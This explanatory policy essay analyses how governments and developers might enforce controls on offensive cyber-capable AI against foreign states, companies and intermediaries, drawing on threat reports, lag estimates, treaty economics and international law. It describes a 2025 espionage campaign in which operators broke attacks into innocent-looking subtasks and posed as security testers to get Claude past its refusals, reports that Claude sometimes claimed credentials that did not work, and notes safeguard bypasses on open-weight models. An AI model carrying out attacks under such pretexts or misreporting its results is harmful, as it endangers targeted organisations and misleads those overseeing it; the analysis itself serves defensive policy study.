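# Enforcing controls on offensive AI against foreign actors outside them

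## What is being controlled, and who is outside the controls?

Controls on offensive AI restrict who may obtain or use AI systems that can carry out an attack or substantially help with one. Most of the current evidence concerns cyberattacks, in which an attacker finds a flaw in someone else's software and writes code (an exploit) to take advantage of it. Governments impose some of the controls, such as export rules on the chips that AI needs. Developers impose others, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, banning accounts or releasing a model only to selected customers. A foreign state or company that never accepted these restrictions can build the same capability, copy it or supply it to others. Governments and researchers disagree about whether controls can last without action against such outsiders.

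### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, detected intruders using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

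The operators had written a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Humans also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

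Outside specialists question that figure. Anthropic named no victims in its report and did not explain how it tied the operators to China. China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid, with the AI working under human direction. She pointed to the model's errors. Anthropic had reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the account overstated, but was still concerned because off-the-shelf tools now make espionage easier.

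The exact percentage matters less for control than where the model ran. The operators worked from abroad, but Claude ran on servers where Anthropic could monitor its use, and over ten days the company banned their accounts as it found them. Banning accounts would not have stopped operators who had their own copy of an equally capable model.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of the original group's set-up.

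It is hard to write a rule against the dangerous ability alone. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that software cannot tell an attacker's request from a defender's, since both ask a model to read code and find its flaws. That overstates the case a little, because Anthropic eventually noticed the 2025 campaign from its sustained pattern of activity. But only whoever runs the model can see such a pattern. In practice, controls therefore apply to things a government or company can withhold, such as chips, accounts and model weights (the model's trained parameters).

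### How the capability spreads

Offensive capability can reach a foreign actor by seven routes, and in most of them nothing physical crosses a border.

| Route | What the foreign actor obtains | Does anything physical cross a border? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors to train and run its own models | Yes, the hardware |
| Rented computing | Time on chips in someone else's data centre | No, only data moves |
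| Hosted access | Answers from a model that its developer runs | No |
| Stolen weights | A private copy of a closed model | No, unless the thief carries out a drive |
| Published weights | A copy that anyone may download | No |
| Distillation | Another model's outputs, as training material | No |
| Independent development | Its own model, from its own research | Only if it imports the chips |

Chips are the exception, which is why governments have relied on controlling them. They are heavy, as Cody observes, and few producers can make them, which gives those who control the supply a chokepoint. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of global AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that can be copied. Renting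 weakens even the hardware chokepoint, because customers abroad can use chips that never leave the country.

Developers have the most control when they host the model, but account checks can fail. In the cases that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, criminals stole customers' API keys (codes that let a customer's software call the model) and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such traffic appears to the developer to come from a legitimate customer.

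In distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong hosted model and trains its own model on the answers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract Claude's capabilities this way, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among them. Anthropic can close the accounts involved, but it cannot control a model that a rival has already trained.

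Publication is even harder to undo. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that after release, users can remove the safeguards and share copies, which the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw.

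The leading example in cyber capability is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains over the previous version to post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a mass of text. Cyber ability grew faster during that stage than the company had expected, and the new model did more than twice as well as the previous one on tests of exploitation. If that account is right, a developer can produce offensive capability while mainly trying to improve programming, without stealing a file or using a foreign account that someone could cut off.

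Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the controls in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, but AISI also found that the safeguards on two earlier Chinese open-weight models barely interfered with its tests.

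### Kinds of foreign actor

A *non-party state* is one that has not accepted a given control. It may be indifferent, or a holdout that refuses to join despite pressure. Such a state can use offensive AI itself, as China allegedly did in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 report describes another case, a Russian-speaking operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A state can also fund or shelter others who use offensive AI.

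*Companies based in non-party states* include Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Their motives are largely commercial, and they may want foreign customers, chips or investors, which gives other governments some leverage that they lack over an intelligence service. Their home government can apply pressure in the opposite direction. A company that publishes its model weights also makes the capability available to anyone who downloads them. When the members of a control are withholding that capability, supplying it from outside is called backfilling.

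*Intermediaries in third countries* sit between the two sides. A trading firm may buy chips and resell them, or a data centre may rent computing to a customer who could not import the hardware. The intermediary's government may support the control but have no law against the transaction, or have a law but too few inspectors to enforce it. Often the intermediary does nothing illegal where it operates.

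*Criminals and other non-state users* seldom build advanced models and take whatever is easiest to get. Those in Anthropic's 2026 cases include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They also include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, as CyberScoop reported. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns of "safety arbitrage", where these users look for the least restrictive AI system in the United States or China. A strict rule in one country then moves them to the other country's models. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection from the Chinese side of a US-China dialogue, adds that the line between state and non-state is blurred because companies, research communities and individual developers often stand between state regulation and private use.

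A smuggler inside a member state belongs to none of these groups. Suppose a trader in a country with chip controls ships processors abroad without a licence. He has broken his own country's law, so its police can search his warehouse and its courts can convict him without any other government's permission. The buyer may have broken no law in his own country, whose government may even have ordered the chips. To reach him, the controlling state has to put pressure on people outside its jurisdiction, which risks a quarrel with another government. Active enforcement, meaning measures that deny, penalise or disrupt what outsiders do, covers the buyer and leaves the trader to ordinary policing.

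The same shipment can involve both problems, which makes them easy to confuse. Convicting the trader closes one channel, but the buyer can look for another trader, rent computing or turn to domestic chips, and a developer such as Z.ai can go on improving its models in the meantime. Many smuggling convictions are therefore evidence that a state polices its own market, but only weak evidence that the control binds anyone abroad. Criminal hackers can present either problem, depending on their home government. If it treats hacking as a crime and acts on it, they are a matter for police cooperation, but if it protects them, the difficulty lies with that government.

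### The lag between closed and open models

How long a control can delay outsiders depends on the lag between when the leading developers first have a capability and when it becomes available from an outsider. The easiest lag to measure is the one between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and open-weight models.

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Lee and Barry looked at when closed models had reached a similar score on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index that scores models on cybersecurity. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and two closed models from April scored slightly higher than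 GLM-5.3: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 162 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with 165. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

That count ends on the date of the comparison. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, so the same scores imply a lag of roughly five months when measured from release to release.

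AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing release dates. In July it estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models from February. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to chain many steps together without help. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks.

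In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June.

The estimates agree well enough to support a lag of about half a year, with some reservations. AISI's July tests had no active defenders, so their results do not translate directly into successful attacks on guarded systems. The lag also describes when a capability becomes available to everyone, and an intelligence service that stole a model's weights would not have to wait that long. Older models can still do harm after newer ones appear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and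 the model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser at about $1,000 each.

### Three senses in which a control can hold

People who argue over whether a control "holds" often have different standards in mind. The strictest is permanent denial, under which outsiders never get the capability. No control can meet this standard for anything a published model can already do, because nobody can recall the copies. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that states can no longer confine offensive AI to benign users, and he agrees. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was more reserved about the models available that summer. It judged GLM-5.2 to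 be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date, but still significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Permanent denial remains conceivable for abilities that open models don't yet have, though open models have been improving every few months.

A control can also succeed by permanently limiting how many actors have the capability. A few well-funded states might have it while most governments and nearly all criminals do not. Chip scarcity helps maintain this limit because few organisations can train a leading model from scratch. Publishing models weakens it. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, anyone with the hardware to run it gained a capability that a handful of developers had offered only through accounts they controlled. The limit therefore depends heavily on the release decisions of a few companies, several of them in China.

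The most modest standard is to delay outsiders' access to the capability long enough for others to prepare. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic acted on the same idea in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became openly available in the autumn. As the Firefox experiment demonstrated, a vulnerability is still open to attack until someone writes the repair and users install it, so a six-month lead does little for an organisation that takes a year to update its systems.

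## Why might a control fail if outsiders are left alone?

A control that only delays offensive AI can still be worth having if outsiders do not cut the delay short. Many writers on AI governance expect outsiders to do so unless someone stops them. This argument has a strong and a weak form, and writers often switch between them.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that no control on offensive AI lasts without active enforcement against outsiders. A single control that served its purpose without enforcement abroad would refute it. The weak claim is that enforcement lengthens a control's useful life, the period in which outsiders still lack the capability and members can use their head start. The same example would not refute this claim, which is false only if enforcement adds no time to that period or takes away more than it adds.

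In The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis argue that efforts towards a treaty on lethal AI systems face a "spoiler problem", in which rogue states, non-state actors and unprincipled newcomers exploit the restraint of everyone else. They warn that the measures "may be dead on arrival" without enforcement mechanisms, which would probably be needed before negotiators finish a treaty. The article ends with a more modest claim, that their policies would at least slow adversaries' adoption of autonomous weapons and give American and allied militaries time to adapt. Their remedies are also more domestic than their argument suggests. They want sanctions on irresponsible actors and export controls on advanced software, but the step they urge the president to take immediately is an order barring federally funded researchers from publishing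 certain code without a waiver.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. It holds that one reckless project outside the agreement could nullify the sacrifices of every state inside it, because MIRI believes a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Cyber capability differs because one more company with a model that writes exploits makes attacks cheaper and more common, and the damage depends on how many targets still have the flaws. A control on cyber capability can keep some of its value even if some companies remain outside it, so the claim that a single outsider could nullify it needs a different argument.

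If outsiders will supply a capability anyway, a government could also drop the restriction instead of trying to stop them. Uren looked at the open-weight models of mid-2026 and concluded that the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos was moot. The better choice depends on how much time enforcement could add.

### The fastest willing supplier

Anyone looking for an offensive capability needs only one source. The capability therefore becomes available on the earliest date at which any supplier is both able and willing to provide it:

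T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Here T₁ is the time at which supplier 1 would provide the capability, and so on. If three suppliers would be ready after 6, 10 and 15 months, for example, the capability would still arrive in month 6 even if the two slower ones were stopped. Stopping only the fastest would delay it to month 10.

A developer's willingness to supply a buyer matters as much as its skill. The leading closed developers have the capability from the start, but they don't count toward the minimum for any buyer they manage to refuse. The minimum also differs between buyers because few of them can steal a model.

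Nobody knows these dates in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore treats each route as a random event that is equally likely to happen in any month, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the routes are independent of one another, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total:

average wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Each λ is the rate of one route, so a route that takes three years on average has a rate of one third per year. With three such routes, the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. Closing one route raises the wait to 18 months, and closing a second raises it to three years. An enforcement campaign that stops after the first closure therefore gains only six of the 24 months of delay that closing both would add.

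In practice some routes are much faster than others. If one takes six months on average and two others take three years each, the average wait until the first succeeds is four and a half months. Shutting both slow routes raises it only to six months, whereas shutting the fast one raises it to 18. A government that targets the routes easiest to police may therefore achieve very little.

The formula assumes that imitators progress independently, but a cheaper training method would speed up imitators in several countries at once. Commey also simplifies by treating a substitute as either adequate or not for a particular task. A foreign model might match the leading one at finding flaws and still be far worse at running an intrusion by itself, so a control can fail for one task while it holds for another.

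Commey's main concern is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, those attackers will have the capability for longer than the defenders. The restriction may still be worth keeping, because it also shuts out opportunists who would never find a substitute. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping access controlled came out best in 18.3 percent of them. That share fell from 25.3 percent in the quarter of the range where attackers found substitutes most slowly to 12.9 percent in the quarter where they found them fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a larger effect, raising the share from 2.5 percent in its lowest quarter to 38.2 percent in its highest. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities,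 but they suggest that a control can be useful against casual attackers long after it has stopped constraining a capable state.

### How backfilling weakens the members

A willing outside supplier also gives members less reason to keep the control. A member's firms lose sales to a foreign competitor and pay for customer checks. If the buyer gets the capability just as soon, the member gets no benefit from these costs.

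Suppose a member values each month of delay at 2 units and loses 10 units by complying. A six-month delay is worth 12 units, so the member gains from the control. If backfilling cuts the delay to four months, the delay is worth only 8 units and the member is better off leaving. If it then leaves and begins to sell, it may shorten the delay further for the remaining members. A member that loses less by complying might stay for a four-month delay but leave when the delay falls to two.

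MIRI expects that less cautious foreign firms would undercut firms in member states, and that the undercut firms would then lobby against membership. It also expects that researchers might move abroad, and that members might secretly place work in countries outside the agreement, which would damage trust even among those who kept to it. Members would also need to monitor outsiders. That burden would be heaviest for small countries with little intelligence capacity, and greatest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. These are predictions about a treaty that does not exist, but most of them would apply equally to a control on cyber capability.

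They also assume that members judge a control by its results. A government may refuse to let its own companies arm an adversary, regardless of what other countries sell. In that case, it has no reason to drop the control when a foreign firm makes the sale instead.

### Barrett on treaties that nobody can impose

Environmental economists studied the problem of outsiders well before it arose for AI. Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) begins with the fact that no higher authority can make states join a treaty or stay in it. An agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each state finds it worthwhile to stay in and to punish those that don't. Free riding makes this difficult, because every country benefits when others protect the ozone layer or the climate and would prefer to leave the expense to them.

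Barrett argues that governments and lawyers, who often concentrate on whether members comply with an agreement, need to solve participation first. A state that dislikes its obligations can give notice and withdraw, and then it has nothing to comply with. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the other members can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to deter that, they can deter smaller breaches too.

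The threat of punishment is hard to make credible because punishment usually hurts the countries that carry it out. A greater temptation to free ride requires heavier penalties, which members are less likely to impose. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the greatest gains. States may instead agree on a treaty that everyone can sign because it requires little. A long list of signatories therefore does not prove that a treaty has overcome free riding.

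Trade sanctions can sometimes persuade outsiders to join a treaty. When members cut production of a harmful good, output may shift to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage. Members then have their own reason to block the outsiders' goods, which makes the threat of sanctions believable. Barrett thinks this explains why sanctions worked for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Once enough countries have joined, the rest prefer to join too, so members never have to carry out the threat.

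Backfilling is a form of leakage. Losing business to an outsider tempts members to leave, but it can also motivate them to act together against the outsider. Their choice depends on how much they would lose by acting and whether enough of them act at the same time.

Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders, which benefit from preventing damage without contributing to it. He would not have members punish countries that do damage but have no stake in preventing it. Poorer countries may need compensation before it is fair to threaten them.

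### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how large a penalty would have to be. In his proposal, members adopt a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions and place a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. A country joins when

penalty avoided + benefits of membership > cost of complying

Nordhaus considers whether the United States would join the club if the target price were $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and the other high-income countries were already members. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out, because it would bear the cost of its own emission cuts while most of the benefit went to other countries. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out, and by joining it would gain $36.7 billion from the tariffs it could charge the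 countries still outside. Joining would therefore leave it $44.1 billion better off (15.6 + 36.7 − 8.2), so it joins. Most of the incentive comes from charging tariffs to outsiders, and that part would disappear if everyone joined.

He then simulated the decisions of 15 countries and regions under four target prices and tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

| Target price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
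|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with unstable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with unstable membership |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

The cost of complying rises steeply with the target carbon price, while the harm a tariff does to an outsider stays about the same. Small penalties can therefore support a modest agreement, but even large ones can barely support a demanding one. With moderate tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because so few countries joined.

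Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) dropped that assumption in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* and let non-members retaliate with their own trade taxes. Every country still joined the club, but the highest carbon price they would all accept depended on the founders. It was $53 per ton when the European Union and the United States founded the club, and $89 when China was also a founder. The $89 price achieved 68 percent of the emission cuts that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would bring. A penalty works much better when the outsider can end it by changing its policy. Border taxes on the carbon in imports, which countries could not escape by joining a club, achieved only 3.4 percent of those cuts.

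Economists do not all agree that sanctions help. *Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Policy*, or more exactly its game-theoretic models, 

shows how they can backfire. Sanctions protect a country's firms from unfair competition and so make it cheaper for that country to act alone, which, the study finds, can get in the way of wider cooperation.

### What does not carry over to offensive AI

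Several proposals for AI borrow the idea of a club. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests making access to AI technology or computing depend on participation. It also suggests that states could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without international aviation certification. MIRI proposes banning imports of outsiders' AI services and sharing computing among members. The joining condition in the climate models applies to all of these proposals, but other parts of those models do not.

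The most important difference between a climate club and a control on offensive AI is how members' contributions combine. Emissions cuts add up, so a climate club with 13 of 15 regions achieves most of its intended cuts. If 13 of 15 capable suppliers withhold an offensive model and one of the others publishes it, the control no longer keeps the model from anyone able to run it. High participation is therefore a poor measure of whether the control is working.

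The penalties also differ in how much they hurt those who impose them. Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because they benefit the countries that impose them. Refusing to export chips or sell access to a model costs the seller revenue, so it raises Barrett's problem of punishments that hurt the punisher. An import ban on foreign AI services is closer to a tariff, but it does little to a company that earns nothing in the members' markets.

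Outsiders may also want the capability itself. A country outside a climate club mainly wants to avoid the expense of cutting emissions, whereas a state that wants offensive AI for espionage or war gains an advantage from having it, and that advantage may grow as rivals give theirs up. The countries in Nordhaus's model maximise economic welfare, so a few percentage points of tariff can persuade them to join. A government that thinks its security is at stake may accept far greater losses.

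Finally, a tariff can still work after a country refuses to join, because the country can cut next year's emissions. A threat against a developer has to work before the developer publishes a model's weights, and members may not know that a release is coming. They may also fail to notice a covert programme inside a member state. If so, they can't rely on Barrett's reasoning that deterring non-participation also deters cheating.

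### A worked example

Whether enforcement is worth the effort depends on how far the outsider lags, how long defenders need, and how much longer enforcement would delay the outsider. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider will offer a new capability after 6 months, defenders need 9 months to repair the systems that matter most, and enforcement would delay the outsider by another 6 months. The 6-month lag is close to what AISI and Epoch AI have measured for open-weight models, but the other two figures are invented.

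Enforcement delays the outsider's arrival from month 6 to month 12, so the defenders, who finish in month 9, are three months early instead of three months late. Changing one number at a time gives different results.

| Outsider's lag (months) | Defenders need | Enforcement adds | Outsider arrives, if enforced against | Enforcement is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 6 | Month 12 | Decisive |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | Month 16 | Unnecessary |
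| 2 | 9 | 6 | Month 8 | Useless |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | Month 12 | Unnecessary |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | Month 12 | Useless |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | Month 8 | Useless |

Enforcement is unnecessary if the lag already gives defenders the time they need. It decides the outcome if the lag is too short but the time enforcement adds makes up the difference. If the lag and the added time together are still too short, enforcement is useless for this purpose. With the other figures unchanged, enforcement decides the outcome for any lag from 3 months up to just under 9.

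A government that judges enforcement by how long it delays its target can overestimate the time defenders gain. Suppose enforcement delays the fastest supplier from month 6 to month 12, but another willing supplier is ready in month 8. The capability is then available in month 8, so delaying one company by six months gives defenders only two more months.

"Useless" is also too harsh if each repair brings some benefit before the rest are finished. Defenders who need 15 months may have fixed their most exposed systems by month 12, and six extra months would have helped them do it. The word fits best when protection arrives all at once, as with a replacement system that does nothing until it is complete.

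Real lags and repair times are uncertain, so a sharp cut-off is misleading in another way. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders deploy their protection before an attacker finds a substitute. If both times are random in the way described earlier, and the developer never publishes the model itself, the formula reduces to

chance that defenders finish first = average lag / (average lag + average time defenders need)

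If outsiders lag by an average of 6 months and defenders need an average of 9, the chance that defenders finish in time is 6/15, or 40 percent. If enforcement lengthens the average lag to 12 months, the chance rises to 12/21, or 57 percent. That improvement is still well short of the certainty in the table, and it fits the weak claim better than the strong one. Defenders could also reach 57 percent without enforcement by halving their average time to 4.5 months.

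By this reasoning, a long period of restricted access can help defenders little. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start gives the defenders an 11 percent chance of finishing first, and a permanent head start barely raises that chance.

### When a control could last without enforcement

The strong claim, that enforcement is always necessary, fails in theory if a control can last without it in some circumstances. The models above suggest four.

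Ordinary policing at home is enough if every capable supplier is inside the control and obeys its own government, because outsiders then have no other source. Advanced chips come closest to meeting this condition. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls for their dual civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But a control on chips also encourages smuggling, training methods that need less computing, and new industries outside the control, any of which could end the concentration. The supply of finished models is already less concentrated, with companies in several countries producing them.

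Outsiders may have no interest in the capability. Members can leave a state alone if it neither wants the capability nor has an industry able to make it, because that state does not affect the earliest date of supply. But if Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 is right, a company that only wants to sell a better programming assistant can become a supplier of cyber capability. To be safely left alone, an outsider would therefore also have to lack interest in advanced programming models, or at least in publishing them.

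The joining condition can be met without a penalty if the benefits of membership exceed the burden of complying. No region joined Nordhaus's climate club at a zero tariff, but that club's climate benefits reach members and outsiders alike. Members of an AI club could reserve chips or computing for one another, but withholding these from everyone else is a form of denial, so a reward for joining can amount to enforcement. Extra money or technical help for members would be a clearer example of a reward, because it would leave outsiders no worse off than before the club existed. Barrett doubts that payments alone can do much where an agreement also needs a credible threat to hold it together.

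The outsider's natural lag may also give members all the delay they need. A software company that can find, repair and distribute fixes for its most serious flaws in four months does not need a control that lasts ten. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that early access let defenders remove flaws before attackers used them. But defenders must repeat this work for each new model, and the lag can shrink from one model to the next. At the short end of AISI's July estimate, a company that needs four months would have no time to spare.

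## What can lawfully be done to a country or company that never agreed?

Governments that want to delay an outsider can refuse to sell it chips, punish its suppliers, sabotage its computers or bomb them. If a state has broken no rule, international law permits some of these measures against it and forbids others. Which ones are lawful often depends on treaties that are not about AI.

### Consent and its main exception

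A treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980). Under Article 35, such a state acquires an obligation only if the parties intend to create one and the state expressly accepts it in writing. If 30 governments agreed by treaty to keep exploit-writing models from the public, a 31st that had not accepted the treaty would have no obligation under it to do the same.

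Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, also binds states that never signed a treaty, but it does not impose controls on offensive AI on them. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice (1986) considered a US complaint that Nicaragua had armed itself excessively. It held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise.

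Treaties generally bind governments, which then make laws for companies. A Chinese developer such as Z.ai must obey Chinese law, but it has to obey another country's laws only where that country has a recognised basis for applying them.

The main practical exception to the consent rule is a binding decision of the UN Security Council. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so they can acquire duties they never separately accepted. The closest precedent for a control on technology is the Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which forbids all states from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution also requires every state to pass and enforce suitable laws and set up domestic controls, and it created a committee to follow their progress.

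Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that the Council can act much faster than treaty negotiators. It also notes that the resolution does not authorise force, so its effect depends largely on whether the committee and supportive states can get others to implement it.

Critics object that the Council was acting as a legislator. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that until 2001 even its more ambitious measures were linked to a particular conflict. That year, in Resolution 1373 on terrorism, it began to impose general duties on all states. This lets fifteen governments make rules for all the others without the negotiation and ratification a treaty needs. Sijie Wang, a legal scholar in Shanghai, denies that the Council has acquired legislative powers and notes that it has largely avoided such resolutions in the past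 decade.

A similar resolution on offensive AI could require every state to stop its companies from supplying criminals, which might cover publishing some model weights. But the United States and China, where the leading developers of both closed and open models are based, could each veto it, as could Russia.

### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

Without a Council decision, governments have to rely on their own rights. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that codifies international law, distinguishes two kinds of response. The first, *retorsion*, is unfriendly conduct that breaks none of the responding state's obligations, such as limiting diplomatic contact, ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo. A government may do these things for any reason unless it has promised not to.

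*Countermeasures* are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's assets in breach of an agreement. They become permissible when the target has already committed a wrong against the state taking them. That state must first demand that the target comply with its obligations, and must offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate, involve no force and be as reversible as possible. A government may use them to make the target stop and repair the damage, but not simply to punish it.

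Countermeasures are lawful only against the wrongdoer. If a countermeasure breaks a promise to a third country, it remains unlawful towards that country. A government that takes countermeasures against a target it has wrongly accused may itself be responsible for a breach.

A state that declines to join a control on offensive AI breaks no obligation by declining, so other states cannot take countermeasures against it for that. They can still use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts. Using the capability to attack someone, however, may break international law. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) concludes that the ransomware attack on Costa Rica potentially broke several rules, including the ban on intervention if the attack can be traced to a state.

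Even a state's use of offensive AI may not be enough to justify countermeasures. The intruders who used Claude in 2025 were spying. The legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no rule makes espionage wrongful in itself, so a victim would need to find some other breach in how the intruders operated. It is also unsettled whether a victim's allies may take countermeasures on its behalf. The Commission called the practice embryonic and left the question open.

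The main measures, from mildest to most severe, face different tests.

| Measure | Legal test | Against an outsider that has broken no obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade | No commitment to keep trading, or a valid exception | Usually lawful |
| Listing a company | The list governs the state's own territory and nationals | Usually lawful |
| Secondary sanctions | The penalty is loss of access to the state's own market, or the state has a real link to the conduct | Lawful in principle if limited to market access, otherwise disputed |
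| Seizure in port | The cargo breaks the port state's law | Usually lawful |
| Seizure on the high seas | Consent of the ship's flag state, or another recognised ground | Unlawful without one |
| Cyber disruption | No use of force and no coercive intervention | Disputed |
| Armed force | Consent, Security Council authorisation or self-defence | Unlawful without one of these |

### Refusing to trade

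The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to continue. The United States had such an obligation under its 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua. The court decided by twelve votes to three that the general embargo of May 1985, together with US attacks on Nicaraguan territory, broke that treaty. Without a treaty, the same embargo could have been retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful act.

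Most trading countries, including the United States and China, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another. In the second part of EJIL: Talk!'s *Secondary Sanctions*, the international law scholars Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert observe that it is fairly easy to show that sanctions on a whole sector breach treaty obligations towards the target. A government defending a chip embargo would therefore rely mainly on the WTO's security exception. This lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in circumstances that include arms trafficking, supplies for armed forces, war and other emergencies in international relations.

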